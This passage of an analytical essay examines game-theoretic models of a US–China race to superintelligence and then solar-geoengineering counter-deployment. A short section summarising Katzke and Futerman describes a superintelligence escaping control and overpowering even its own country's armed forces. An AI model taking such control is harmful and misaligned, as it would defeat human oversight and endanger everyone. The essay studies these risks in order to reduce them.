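The two countries in that model are evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a model in which one country can be ahead. The choice in its model is also different, between racing and a moratorium.

Each state's payoff is 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. An uncontrolled superintelligence causes each state a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction may be worse than winning is good. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence.

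The probability of winning depends on the capability gap, *Δ*, and on technological uncertainty, *σ*. The capability gap combines factors such as computing power and research progress. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage equal to an extra 0.15 of capability.

These illustrative figures use the formulas in the paper's appendix, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If the states are level and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, for a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If *C* is above about 1.6, this payoff is below 0.5 and a mutual pause is stable.

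Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win with a system just as dangerous as before. A state would pause under these conditions only if *C* were above about 8.9.

If the frontrunner's lead is instead 0.3, twice the gain from racing, it will probably win even if the laggard races. Racing against a laggard that has paused would raise its chance of winning only from 95% to 99%. That increase is too small to justify a 15% risk of losing control, so the frontrunner pauses at any positive *C*, whatever the laggard does. The laggard has little to lose, because its chance of winning is only 5% if both pause. Racing alone raises that chance to 18%, so it keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.9.

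| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Stable outcome if the states are level | Stable outcome if one leads by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman also produced these two. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, and the states have to coordinate on the better outcome. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

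A lead therefore removes the frontrunner's reason to race, and once the frontrunner is sure to pause, the laggard no longer has to worry about trusting it. But the lead also makes the laggard more reckless. Because a mutual pause needs the consent of the more reluctant party, the potential catastrophe has to be more than twice as bad as when the two are level before both will stop. Even a lead of 0.1 raises the required *C* from 1.6 to 2.8. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to keep China behind. If the model is right, succeeding would make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

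Changing the other two quantities helps a pause more straightforwardly. If the states are level and the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable above a *C* of about 0.8, and a state will pause alone above 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has a similar effect, with thresholds of about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe this quantity as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always succeeds in their formulas, so the quantity actually measures how much luck counts relative to capability.

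The American lead over China on this scale is also unknown, because nobody has measured the combined gap in computing power, research progress and national wealth. Whether pausing alone would be in the United States' interest depends on whether that lead is closer to 0 or to 0.3.

### A pause that ends with someone winning

The bigger difficulty is that restraint in these models still allows the system to be built. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that holds back still develops AGI, but more slowly and carefully. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual moratorium ends with one of the two states safely building superintelligence. The frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 is so willing to pause partly because it expects to win 95% of the time anyway. A treaty under which nobody builds the system would remove that prospect.

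As a rough calculation, suppose that both states have stopped and that each values the present situation at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing everything. A state that secretly restarted would be the only one building. At the same 15% risk, its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it would gain by cheating unless *C* were above about 2.3. The same frontrunner that would pause at any positive *C* would therefore need a much greater fear of catastrophe to keep the agreement. With its rival stopped, it might also believe that it could take its time and build safely, in which case even a large *C* might not deter it.

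*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a real halt, in which neither side builds and nothing happens. Call the gain from winning *w*, the loss from a catastrophe *d*, and the probability that the winner loses control *q*. Breaking the halt is then worth (1 − *q*)*w* − *qd*. If *q* is above *w*/(*w* + *d*), this value is negative and the game is a trust game. That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

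The essay partly answers Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. He argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that on the safety advocates' own account, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%. By the formula, however, 50% is the threshold only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and few people would say that about human extinction. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

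Ash's fear of losing doesn't appear in the formula. The harm from losing matters only if the other side builds, so it cannot by itself turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does make trust harder, because a government with more to lose will want to be more confident that its rival will stop too.

The argument's weak point is the ratio of *d* to *w*. A commenter on the essay suggests that someone who cares about the very long run might value winning as highly as they fear extinction, since the winner could shape everything that follows. An ageing leader might also hope that superintelligence would keep him alive. Such people could apply the formula correctly and still conclude that they should race at risks that would horrify most of the public, because they would assign different values to *d* and *w*.

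### The 15% and other inputs

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of experts. The typical estimate for human extinction is about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance to comparably bad outcomes, and an earlier survey estimated a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad result. These surveys estimate the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely.

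The same figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so in this model a less dangerous race is also a slower one. If racing instead brought the same speed with only a 5% risk, a mutual pause between level states would need a *C* of about 6.8 rather than 1.6. Officials who think their engineers can race fairly safely will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where Roussel and colleagues see a trust game, even if they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

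Both models also treat each state as a single actor and give the two states the same beliefs. Disagreement between governments could ruin a pause that is stable in the models. If, in the earlier example where racing is worth 16, one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 20, the less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would hold back if the other did too, but it knows the other won't, so it races as well. The outcome depends on the less worried government, much as it depends on the most optimistic actor in the unilateralist's curse.

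The people who decide for a government may not suffer the losses that the model assigns to the state. Roussel and colleagues give the example of America's four-year election cycle, which rewards policies that bring benefits before the next vote. A president who believes the danger is ten years away and the economic boom two may race even though the country would be better off waiting.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

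Katzke and Futerman also conclude that states face a trust game, but they use a different argument. They accept racing advocates' claims about how powerful superintelligence would be, then argue that this power makes the race much more dangerous for the state that wins it.

For superintelligence to give one state a decisive military advantage, they reason, progress would have to come in a sudden leap, because rivals would notice gradual progress and could keep up or interfere. But a sudden leap would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on its predecessors may fail on a far more capable one. A system that could defeat the armed forces of other great powers could also defeat those of its own country.

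Winning the race also creates a danger at home. The company, project leader or branch of the security services that controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman consider this especially awkward for those who want America to win in order to protect democracy. Keeping the research secret doesn't help much either. If spies can steal it, the race produces no lead, and if they can't, a frightened rival may resort to force.

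Their payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. The argument depends mostly on the gap between 10 and 2. A payoff of only 2 implies that a state that wins unopposed is hardly better off than one caught in a race. Someone who trusted the American government to control a superintelligence and hand back power afterwards might replace the 2 with 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

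Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which building is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. It regards these two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. A credible agreement that cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10% would reverse the decision. Aschenbrenner could accept this reasoning, since he claims that no agreement would be credible enough. On this point the two sides disagree more about verification than about what kind of game the states are playing.

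They do disagree about what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, the view in international relations that states care above all about their own survival. Such states want superintelligence only to stop others from using it against them. If they were sure that no rival would build it, they would gain nothing by building it themselves, and any risk would be a reason to stop. In the LessWrong essay's formula, their *w* is zero. States that also want wealth, cures or supremacy have a positive *w*, and may break an agreement even when they have every reason to trust it.

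Public statements suggest both fear of rivals and desire for the prize. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Fear of China could explain that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds more like desire for the prize. Politicians have reasons to exaggerate both motives, so such statements aren't strong evidence of how they'd act if a verifiable agreement were available.

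Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that winning an AI race may not let a country dominate its rivals, because that may require being far ahead and not merely first to some milestone. Such a lead is hard to keep. AI companies' security generally rates two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would withstand a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations, so a rival could steal a leading model instead of building one. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one. If an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, produced a large lead, it would also make it more likely that nobody remained in control.

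They illustrate the argument with payoffs that start as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. The dangers of a race lower the value of mutual racing to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the value of racing alone to 3. Racing is then no better than restraint against a rival who holds back, and they conclude that it is no longer dominant. That is strictly true, but a state with even a slight doubt about its rival would still race, because racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Restraint can be the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than 3. They warn against reading much into the numbers, and look to deterrence and cooperation to make rivals less likely to race.

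### Whether the rival is racing at all

Nearly everyone agrees that if two states are evenly matched and one is certain to race, it is a bad idea for the other to stop alone unless the catastrophe would be extremely harmful. The American Enterprise Institute is right about that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do against a rival that is certain to race no matter what, because they think no real rival is like that.

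The institute cites as evidence Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has made it a national goal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many leading models had published weights. They would expect none of this in a real race. Abraham and colleagues point to signs that China cares more about using AI across its economy than about building the most advanced models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

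If they are right, Washington's choice is between mutual restraint and racing alone, and it may not be alone for long. A Chinese government that sees the United States racing has more reason to race too, and to doubt that it could ever reach an agreement. By racing because it expects China to, the United States could cause China to race. But China could also change course for reasons unrelated to American policy, and a government planning for the next decade can't rely on its rival's present lack of interest.

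Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful than most because they think governments' estimate of *C* is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the Biden administration's order on AI safety that October. In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about catastrophic risks, and several later set up AI safety institutes.

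I don't think this evidence carries the weight that they put on it.

Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Voters and scientists may also worry about AI without their government being willing to give up a lead. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which presents the same model to general readers, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. The evidence is also mostly Western, while a mutual pause would require China's government to be worried enough as well. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but that does not show how he would weigh it against the chance of overtaking the United States.

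## Whether a larger shared catastrophe restrains a race

In the models of the previous section, a worse catastrophe favours restraint because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Tan (2025) concludes nearly the opposite in *The Suicide Region*. If a catastrophe would strike everyone, he argues, its size does not affect whether countries race, and a worse one only widens the range of conditions in which they race at an expected loss.

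He starts with a puzzle in finance. A company that can make an irreversible investment now or later usually does better to wait when the outcome is very uncertain, because it may learn enough to avoid an expensive mistake. Even rivals for a single patent may hold off for this reason. Yet the United States and China are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in disaster.

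### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI, which has an economic value *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The leader, who deploys first, gets a share 1 − *S* of the value, and the follower gets *S*. Tan expects *S* to be close to zero because he thinks the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. The expected payoffs are:

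Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* is above what Tan calls the preemption threshold, *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which doesn't depend on *D*.

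The leader may still expect a loss, because its payoff is positive only if *V* is above a survival threshold of (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival deploy.

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8, *S* is 0 and *D* is 100. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If *V* is 30, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20, so leading is better by 14. If *D* doubles to 200, the expected payoffs fall to −26 and −40, and leading is still better by 14. The preemption threshold stays at 12.5 but the survival threshold rises to 62.5, so the suicide region between them doubles in width.

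If the follower gets part of the prize, the region exists only when *D* is large enough. Tan's paper contains an algebraic slip here. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the correct condition, *D* > *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). In the example, the threshold is about 17 when the follower's share is 0.2. When the share is zero, any chance of catastrophe is enough.

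The probability of the catastrophe still affects the preemption threshold, even though its size cancels out. An AGI that fails brings its owner no prize, so if *π* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 25. In *Nuclear fallacy*, an article for general readers published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan overstates his result when he writes that the rational move is to ignore the risk.

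### Whether the rival is certain to deploy

A player can expect the follower's −20 only if its rival deploys. If nobody deploys, there is no catastrophe and both get 0, so a player in the suicide region does better to deploy only if it is sufficiently sure that its rival will deploy if it does not. In the example, deploying is worth −6, which is better than waiting if the chance of the rival deploying is above 30%. This threshold rises to 65% with a *D* of 200 and 93% with a *D* of 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore favours restraint unless the rival is certain to deploy.

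The table gives one player's payoffs in the same example for two sizes of catastrophe. If both players try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader.

| What the two players do | Payoff if *D* is 50 | Payoff if *D* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player deploys | 4 | −6 |
| Only the rival deploys | −10 | −20 |
| Both try to deploy first | −3 | −13 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with the smaller catastrophe and a trust game with the larger one. The suicide region is the range of values for which Tan's players are in a trust game, and it widens with *D* because a worse catastrophe turns more prisoner's dilemmas into trust games. This undermines his claim that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a trust game, such an agreement can work with the same payoffs if the players have grounds for believing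 each other.

Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy has a possible defence. If the value of AGI keeps growing, it may eventually pass the survival threshold, and each player would then deploy even if the other waited. Knowing this, each would want to deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier moment, much as cooperation unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. But Tan doesn't develop this argument, since his thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment and he leaves the best time to deploy for future research. More safety research during the wait could also make the eventual deployment much less dangerous.

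Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence relies on the same assumption. In his nuclear version, a country that does not attack stays at peace and gets a payoff of 0, and *π* is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, so the threshold rises with the destructiveness of war. As retaliation becomes certain, *π* approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit. He concludes that mutually assured destruction, which deterred both sides in the Cold War, would not deter anyone in an AGI race.

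But this nuclear formula is the same as the survival threshold when *S* is zero. The results differ because Tan assumes a country that waits is left in peace in the nuclear case but faces a rival's deployment in the AI case. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country whose nuclear enemy is about to strike gets a payoff of −4 if it also strikes and −5 if it doesn't, because striking may destroy some of the enemy's missiles. So nuclear peace also depends on trust, unless both sides' weapons are sure to survive an attack.

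Nuclear deterrence still differs from the AGI case because a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate against a particular attacker, whereas nobody controls whether a rival's AGI goes wrong. Proposals to threaten AI projects with sabotage are meant to supply the missing retaliation. The LessWrong essay also offers a closer comparison from the Manhattan Project, when some people feared that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists calculated that the probability was small. Had it been high, two rivals could both have had good reason not to build the bomb, even without a threat of retaliation, as long as each trusted the other not to build it.

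### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

When a rival is certain to race, the models differ on whether the size of the catastrophe matters. This is because they rest on different assumptions about whether a country that holds back alone reduces the total risk.

In Tan's model, a larger shared catastrophe doesn't restrain a race, because the rival's AGI is just as dangerous whether or not anyone else was trying to build one. The shared harm also cancels out in the model by Abraham and colleagues when the rival races, because one racer is enough to cause all of it. The two models differ mainly in what happens when the rival holds back, a case that Tan leaves out of his comparison.

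Restraint lowers the risk slightly in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a country that pauses may still win safely. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, a state facing a racing rival can expect about 0.43 − 0.15*C* if it races and 0.18 − 0.12*C* if it pauses. The coefficients of *C* differ slightly, so *C* doesn't cancel completely when the two options are compared.

A second project might also add a danger of its own, as in the earlier game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both list this among the complications their models leave out. Suppose each deployment has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two deployments then carry a 36% risk, so a player that joins its rival adds 16 percentage points. With a *D* of 100, the added risk lowers the player's expected payoff by 16, while joining gains it at most 7 under the payoffs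 in the last table, so it should wait even if the rival deploys. According to an author's comment on the LessWrong essay, pausing could be the best choice whatever the other side did if a loser's AI could also cause doom.

| Model | Risk if both race | Risk if only the rival races | Effect of a larger catastrophe on the reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan (example above) | 20% | 20% | None |
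| Abraham and colleagues | Full shared cost | Full shared cost | None |
| Roussel and colleagues (level states) | 15% | About 12% | Weakly favours pausing |
| Independent dangers (illustrative) | 36% | 20% | Strongly favours pausing |

Which row is closest to the truth probably depends on the kind of harm. If the first superintelligence escapes control and takes over, a second project hardly matters, and Tan's assumption is reasonable. But each additional system adds to the risk of smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks or the misuse of biological knowledge. A country that pauses also stops producing models that its rival could steal or copy, which might slow the rival down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for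 cooperation, as one would expect if each further project adds to the danger.

In other models, reckless players endanger only themselves. Players who ignore safety in *To regulate or not* (2019) move faster but risk a disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which unsafe choices make the winner more likely to suffer a setback. Its predictions come from an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to always play unsafely. At 60%, it is to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safely and then copy. A large enough risk can therefore restrain a race when the reckless player bears it alone. Tan hopes to create this effect by making the leader liable.

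### Whether a lesser disaster would slow the race

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that frightens governments without doing irreparable damage, would not by itself slow the race, though some people expect it to make governments cooperate. It would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which has no effect on the preemption threshold. Tan's examples of such disasters are a trading program that sets off a financial collapse, a system that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals, and the use of an openly published model to make a new pathogen.

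A larger shared catastrophe could even speed up the race if each player thinks itself more careful than its rival. If a player expects its own AGI to be safe with probability *π*₁ and its rival's with probability *π*₂, and *S* is zero, then leading is better than following by *π*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If *π*₁ is 0.8, *π*₂ is 0.7 and *D* is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The player would then deploy an AGI of no economic value just to prevent its rival from deploying a less safe one. Tan sees this attitude in Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence safety standards, and in Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to its competitors.

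The prediction follows from the model, but a real disaster would both change *D* and provide evidence about how likely these systems are to fail. If both players lowered *π* from 0.8 to 0.5, the advantage of leading in the example would shrink from 14 to 5, and at 0.3 neither would want to lead. The saviour premium would also depend on whose system failed. A company that had caused a disaster might find it harder to believe it was the careful one, and if it came to think its rival was safer, the premium would become negative.

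A public disaster would also inform both sides at once. Each government would know that the other had seen it, and could reasonably become less sure that the other was about to deploy. That matters in the suicide region, where deploying is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to deploy. An accident that one side hid would not have this effect. Abraham and colleagues similarly think that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks.

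Public pressure is missing from Tan's model as well. Abraham and colleagues suggest that even minor accidents could provoke a backlash that stalls development and reduces the first-mover advantage, which drives the race in both models. But the backlash might be much stronger in one country than in the other, and a government facing little opposition at home could use its rival's hesitation to get ahead.

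Tan allows that a severe enough disaster could lead governments to change the payoffs through liability or prize-sharing, so he claims only that fear by itself won't restrain the race. He finds support in 2024 and 2025, when the race accelerated as experts warned of the danger. But it would also have accelerated if governments had not believed the experts, in which case they would not have seen themselves as deploying at an expected loss. Rendall and colleagues are closer to Tan's view of officials. They think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

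### Making the leader pay

To decide how large a liability should be, Tan imagines a planner who counts both players' losses. The planner would deploy only if *V* were above (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which is 62.5 in the original example. The players preempt each other once *V* exceeds 12.5. A liability that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out, and Tan calculates that setting it at 2*D*, or 200, would raise the preemption threshold to the planner's 62.5.

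Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the leader would have to put up the money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account with an independent custodian. The leader would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan's formula doesn't quite match this arrangement, because it counts the loss only when the AGI fails. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 40 would raise the threshold as much as his 200. But a developer with a certificate gets its money back, so the scheme's value depends on how good the certificates are.

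Tan accepts that twice the cost of global ruin is more than any company or government could pay. He thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that the world would survive, and that a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat. The figure of 2*D* is also too low because it counts only the losses of the two racing players and leaves out everybody else, who would suffer the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize.

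Such a liability seems unlikely to bind a state. A national regulator can require a company to make a deposit, but Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies need an authority with coercive power, and no such authority exists above governments. The United States or China would have to let foreigners hold its money and judge its most secret project. Tan also admits that the leader might consider total dominance worth the lost deposit. The leader could presumably take the deposit back once it was dominant.

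### Sharing the prize

Giving the follower a larger share *S* reduces the advantage of leading. Tan calculates that the preemption threshold reaches the planner's when *S* is (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*). This is 0.4 in the example and 0.49 when *D* is 1,000, so the shares must be almost equal for the thresholds to match when the catastrophe is very large. If *S* were exactly one half, nobody would want to lead, since the leader would pay the cost of deployment and get no more than the follower. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because he regards the benefits lost to delay as recoverable.

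His model for this is the windfall clause, a promise by an AI developer to distribute part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea in a race where companies can skimp on safety to improve their chance of winning. When *n* equally matched companies race, each company's expected payoff is the probability of a safe outcome multiplied by 1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *e* measures how much worse losing is than winning. For two companies, the multiplier is one half if the winner takes everything and 1 if losing is as good as winning. In the second case, a company has reason to care only about whether the outcome is safe.

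This could work among companies under a government that enforces contracts. Between states, the winner would have to share after it had won, and if AGI gives it the total dominance that Tan assumes, nobody can make it keep the promise. If the loser can still enforce the promise, the winner isn't so dominant, and the race was less dangerous to begin with. The remedy is therefore least credible where Tan thinks it is most needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning brings complete domination. If they are right, and the loser would keep 30% of the value anyway, the preemption threshold in the original example rises from 12.5 to about 31, though there is still a suicide region up to about 54.

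Tan would combine prize-sharing with inspections. Inspections could let a leader verify that its rival was years from deployment, so it could safely take its time. But they could also reveal that one side was nearly ready, and the other might then rush out an unfinished system in self-defence. Tan relies on the shared prize to prevent this, so the inspections depend on a promise to share the prize, which a dominant winner could break.

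Kapelko proposes a voluntary alternative. An intermediary would help AI laboratories share computing power and data, and charge a fee for each deal. It would spend the fees on safety research, which would lower the survival threshold until the suicide region closed. Laboratories that made deals without the intermediary would lose access to future ones. Kapelko shows that the scheme makes matters worse if too much of the research also speeds up the race. A more basic problem is that the fee has to match the extra harm expected from a deal, so it grows in proportion to *D*, while a laboratory will pay no more than it gains from cooperating. For a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, the right fee would probably drive every laboratory away. If the winner takes nearly everything, the risk also has to fall very far before the region closes. With a follower's share of 1% in the example, the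 chance of catastrophe would have to fall from 20% to about 0.1%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) judges an AI pause by the test Barrett proposed for environmental treaties, which is whether the terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply. Deposits and promised shares fail this test if one side can win outright, because the winner has no interest in complying once it has won. Joint control of the computers would do better, because neither side could deploy without the other's consent.

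## The threat of counter-deployment in models of solar geoengineering

Counter-deployment is the use of one capability to offset or neutralise the effects of another. Deposits and promised shares need somebody to enforce them, but a country that could undo whatever its rival did would not need an enforcer, and a rival that knew this might not act at all.

Economists have developed the theory furthest for solar geoengineering. One country could cool the planet cheaply, as the free-driver in Weitzman's model does, and another might be able to warm it again. Each country's gains and losses depend mainly on global temperature, so the game is simple enough to solve, and economists can use climate data to estimate its parameters roughly. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni 2024) reviews the theory and related laboratory experiments. Weitzman's model leaves out sanctions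 and counter-geoengineering, as *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) points out, but later models include counter-geoengineering.

### Two ways to reverse the cooling

Parker, Horton and Keith, in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018), distinguish two kinds of counter-geoengineering. Countervailing measures add an agent with the opposite effect, such as a greenhouse gas or particles coated to trap heat. Neutralising measures remove or disable the original agent. For example, aircraft might release a substance that makes the reflective particles clump together and fall out of the stratosphere. Parker and colleagues prefer neutralising measures because they add no new warming effect, leave less room for miscalculation and may look less hostile. But they have to suit the agent they target, while a countervailing gas could offset any method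 of cooling.

They set three conditions for a credible threat. The countermeasure must cost little compared with the damage the threatening country expects from the cooling, though it may cost more than the cooling itself. Its side effects must be tolerable. It must also not stay in the atmosphere much longer than the agent it opposes. Sulphur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, lasts for more than 3,000 years, so releasing it could do catastrophic and lasting damage instead of just offsetting the cooling. Besides meeting these conditions, the threat must be known to the other side.

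de Bolle and Kolemen (2024), in *Counter-Geoengineering*, propose methane as an agent that is already available. Russia might want a warmer climate for its farms and Arctic shipping. By leaking an extra quarter of its natural gas production, about 0.12 billion tonnes of methane a year, it could cancel almost all of a modest cooling programme at first and about 90% of it after five years. De Bolle and Kolemen call this cheap, which is doubtful. They cite a cost of about $2.25 billion a year for large-scale cooling, and a quarter of Russia's gas is probably worth much more than that. Methane also lasts about 12 years, longer than the reflective particles, so it meets the third condition only loosely. If both sides later agreed to stop, the particles would fall out first and leave the extra methane behind, and the planet would warm faster than if neither had started.

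### Who has the last word

In the game that Parker and colleagues describe, country A decides whether to cool the planet, and country B then decides whether to counteract it. A would like to cool unopposed. If A does cool, B would rather counteract it than put up with it. Both would rather have no intervention than two that cancel out. A can foresee that B would counteract any cooling and leave A worse off, so A does nothing, and B gets its way without using its countermeasure.

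This is deterrence by denial, which dissuades an act by making it likely to fail. Its great advantage is that B would want to carry out the threat. Threats of punishment are less credible, because a country that has failed to prevent an act may gain nothing by retaliating.

*Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) shows that the result depends on B deciding after A. If B has to decide first, or both decide at once, A does better by cooling, whatever B does. B knows this and counteracts, so both intervene. Heyen and colleagues think simultaneous decisions are the most realistic, since a country could release a warming gas before any cooling began. That is true of countervailing agents but less convincing for neutralising ones, which have nothing to remove until the cooling has started.

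Parker and colleagues also warn that in a real dispute, neither government would know how determined the other was, and each might escalate in the hope that the other would back down. A country with a countermeasure could also block cooling that nearly everyone else wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. Such a veto would shift the free-driver's power to the most reluctant country.

### Clash, moratorium or joint deployment

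Heyen and colleagues model two countries that disagree about how much cooling is best. In the first stage, they can sign one of two treaties. A moratorium commits both to no intervention of either kind, while a deployment treaty commits them to the levels that give the best combined result. Neither can pay the other to sign. A treaty is stable if both prefer it to what would happen without one. If they don't sign, they choose their own levels simultaneously in the second stage, and the temperature depends on the sum of their choices.

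In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, each country loses half the squared distance between its ideal level of cooling and the actual level, plus 0.25*g*² for an effort of *g*, where a negative *g* means warming. Each country's best choice is then to close two thirds of the gap between its ideal and the level that the other's effort alone would produce.

Suppose country A wants 6 units of cooling and country B wants 1. If only cooling is possible, A cools by 4, and B, which already has more cooling than it wants, does nothing. If both countries can also warm the planet, B responds to A's 4 units of cooling with 2 units of warming. A then raises its cooling to 5.3, B raises its warming to 2.9, and so on, until A is cooling by 6.4 and B is warming by 3.6, which leaves a net cooling of 2.8. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash. The escalation stops only because each extra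 unit of effort costs more than the last.

The table compares this pair of countries with a second pair, which want 2 and −2. Each cell gives A's loss and then B's.

| Outcome | A wants 6, B wants 1 | A wants 2, B wants −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A acts alone and B cannot respond | 6 and 4.5 | 0.7 and 5.6 |
| Clash | 15.4 and 4.9 | 6 and 6 |
| Moratorium | 18 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Joint deployment | 4.8 and 2.8 | 2 and 2 |

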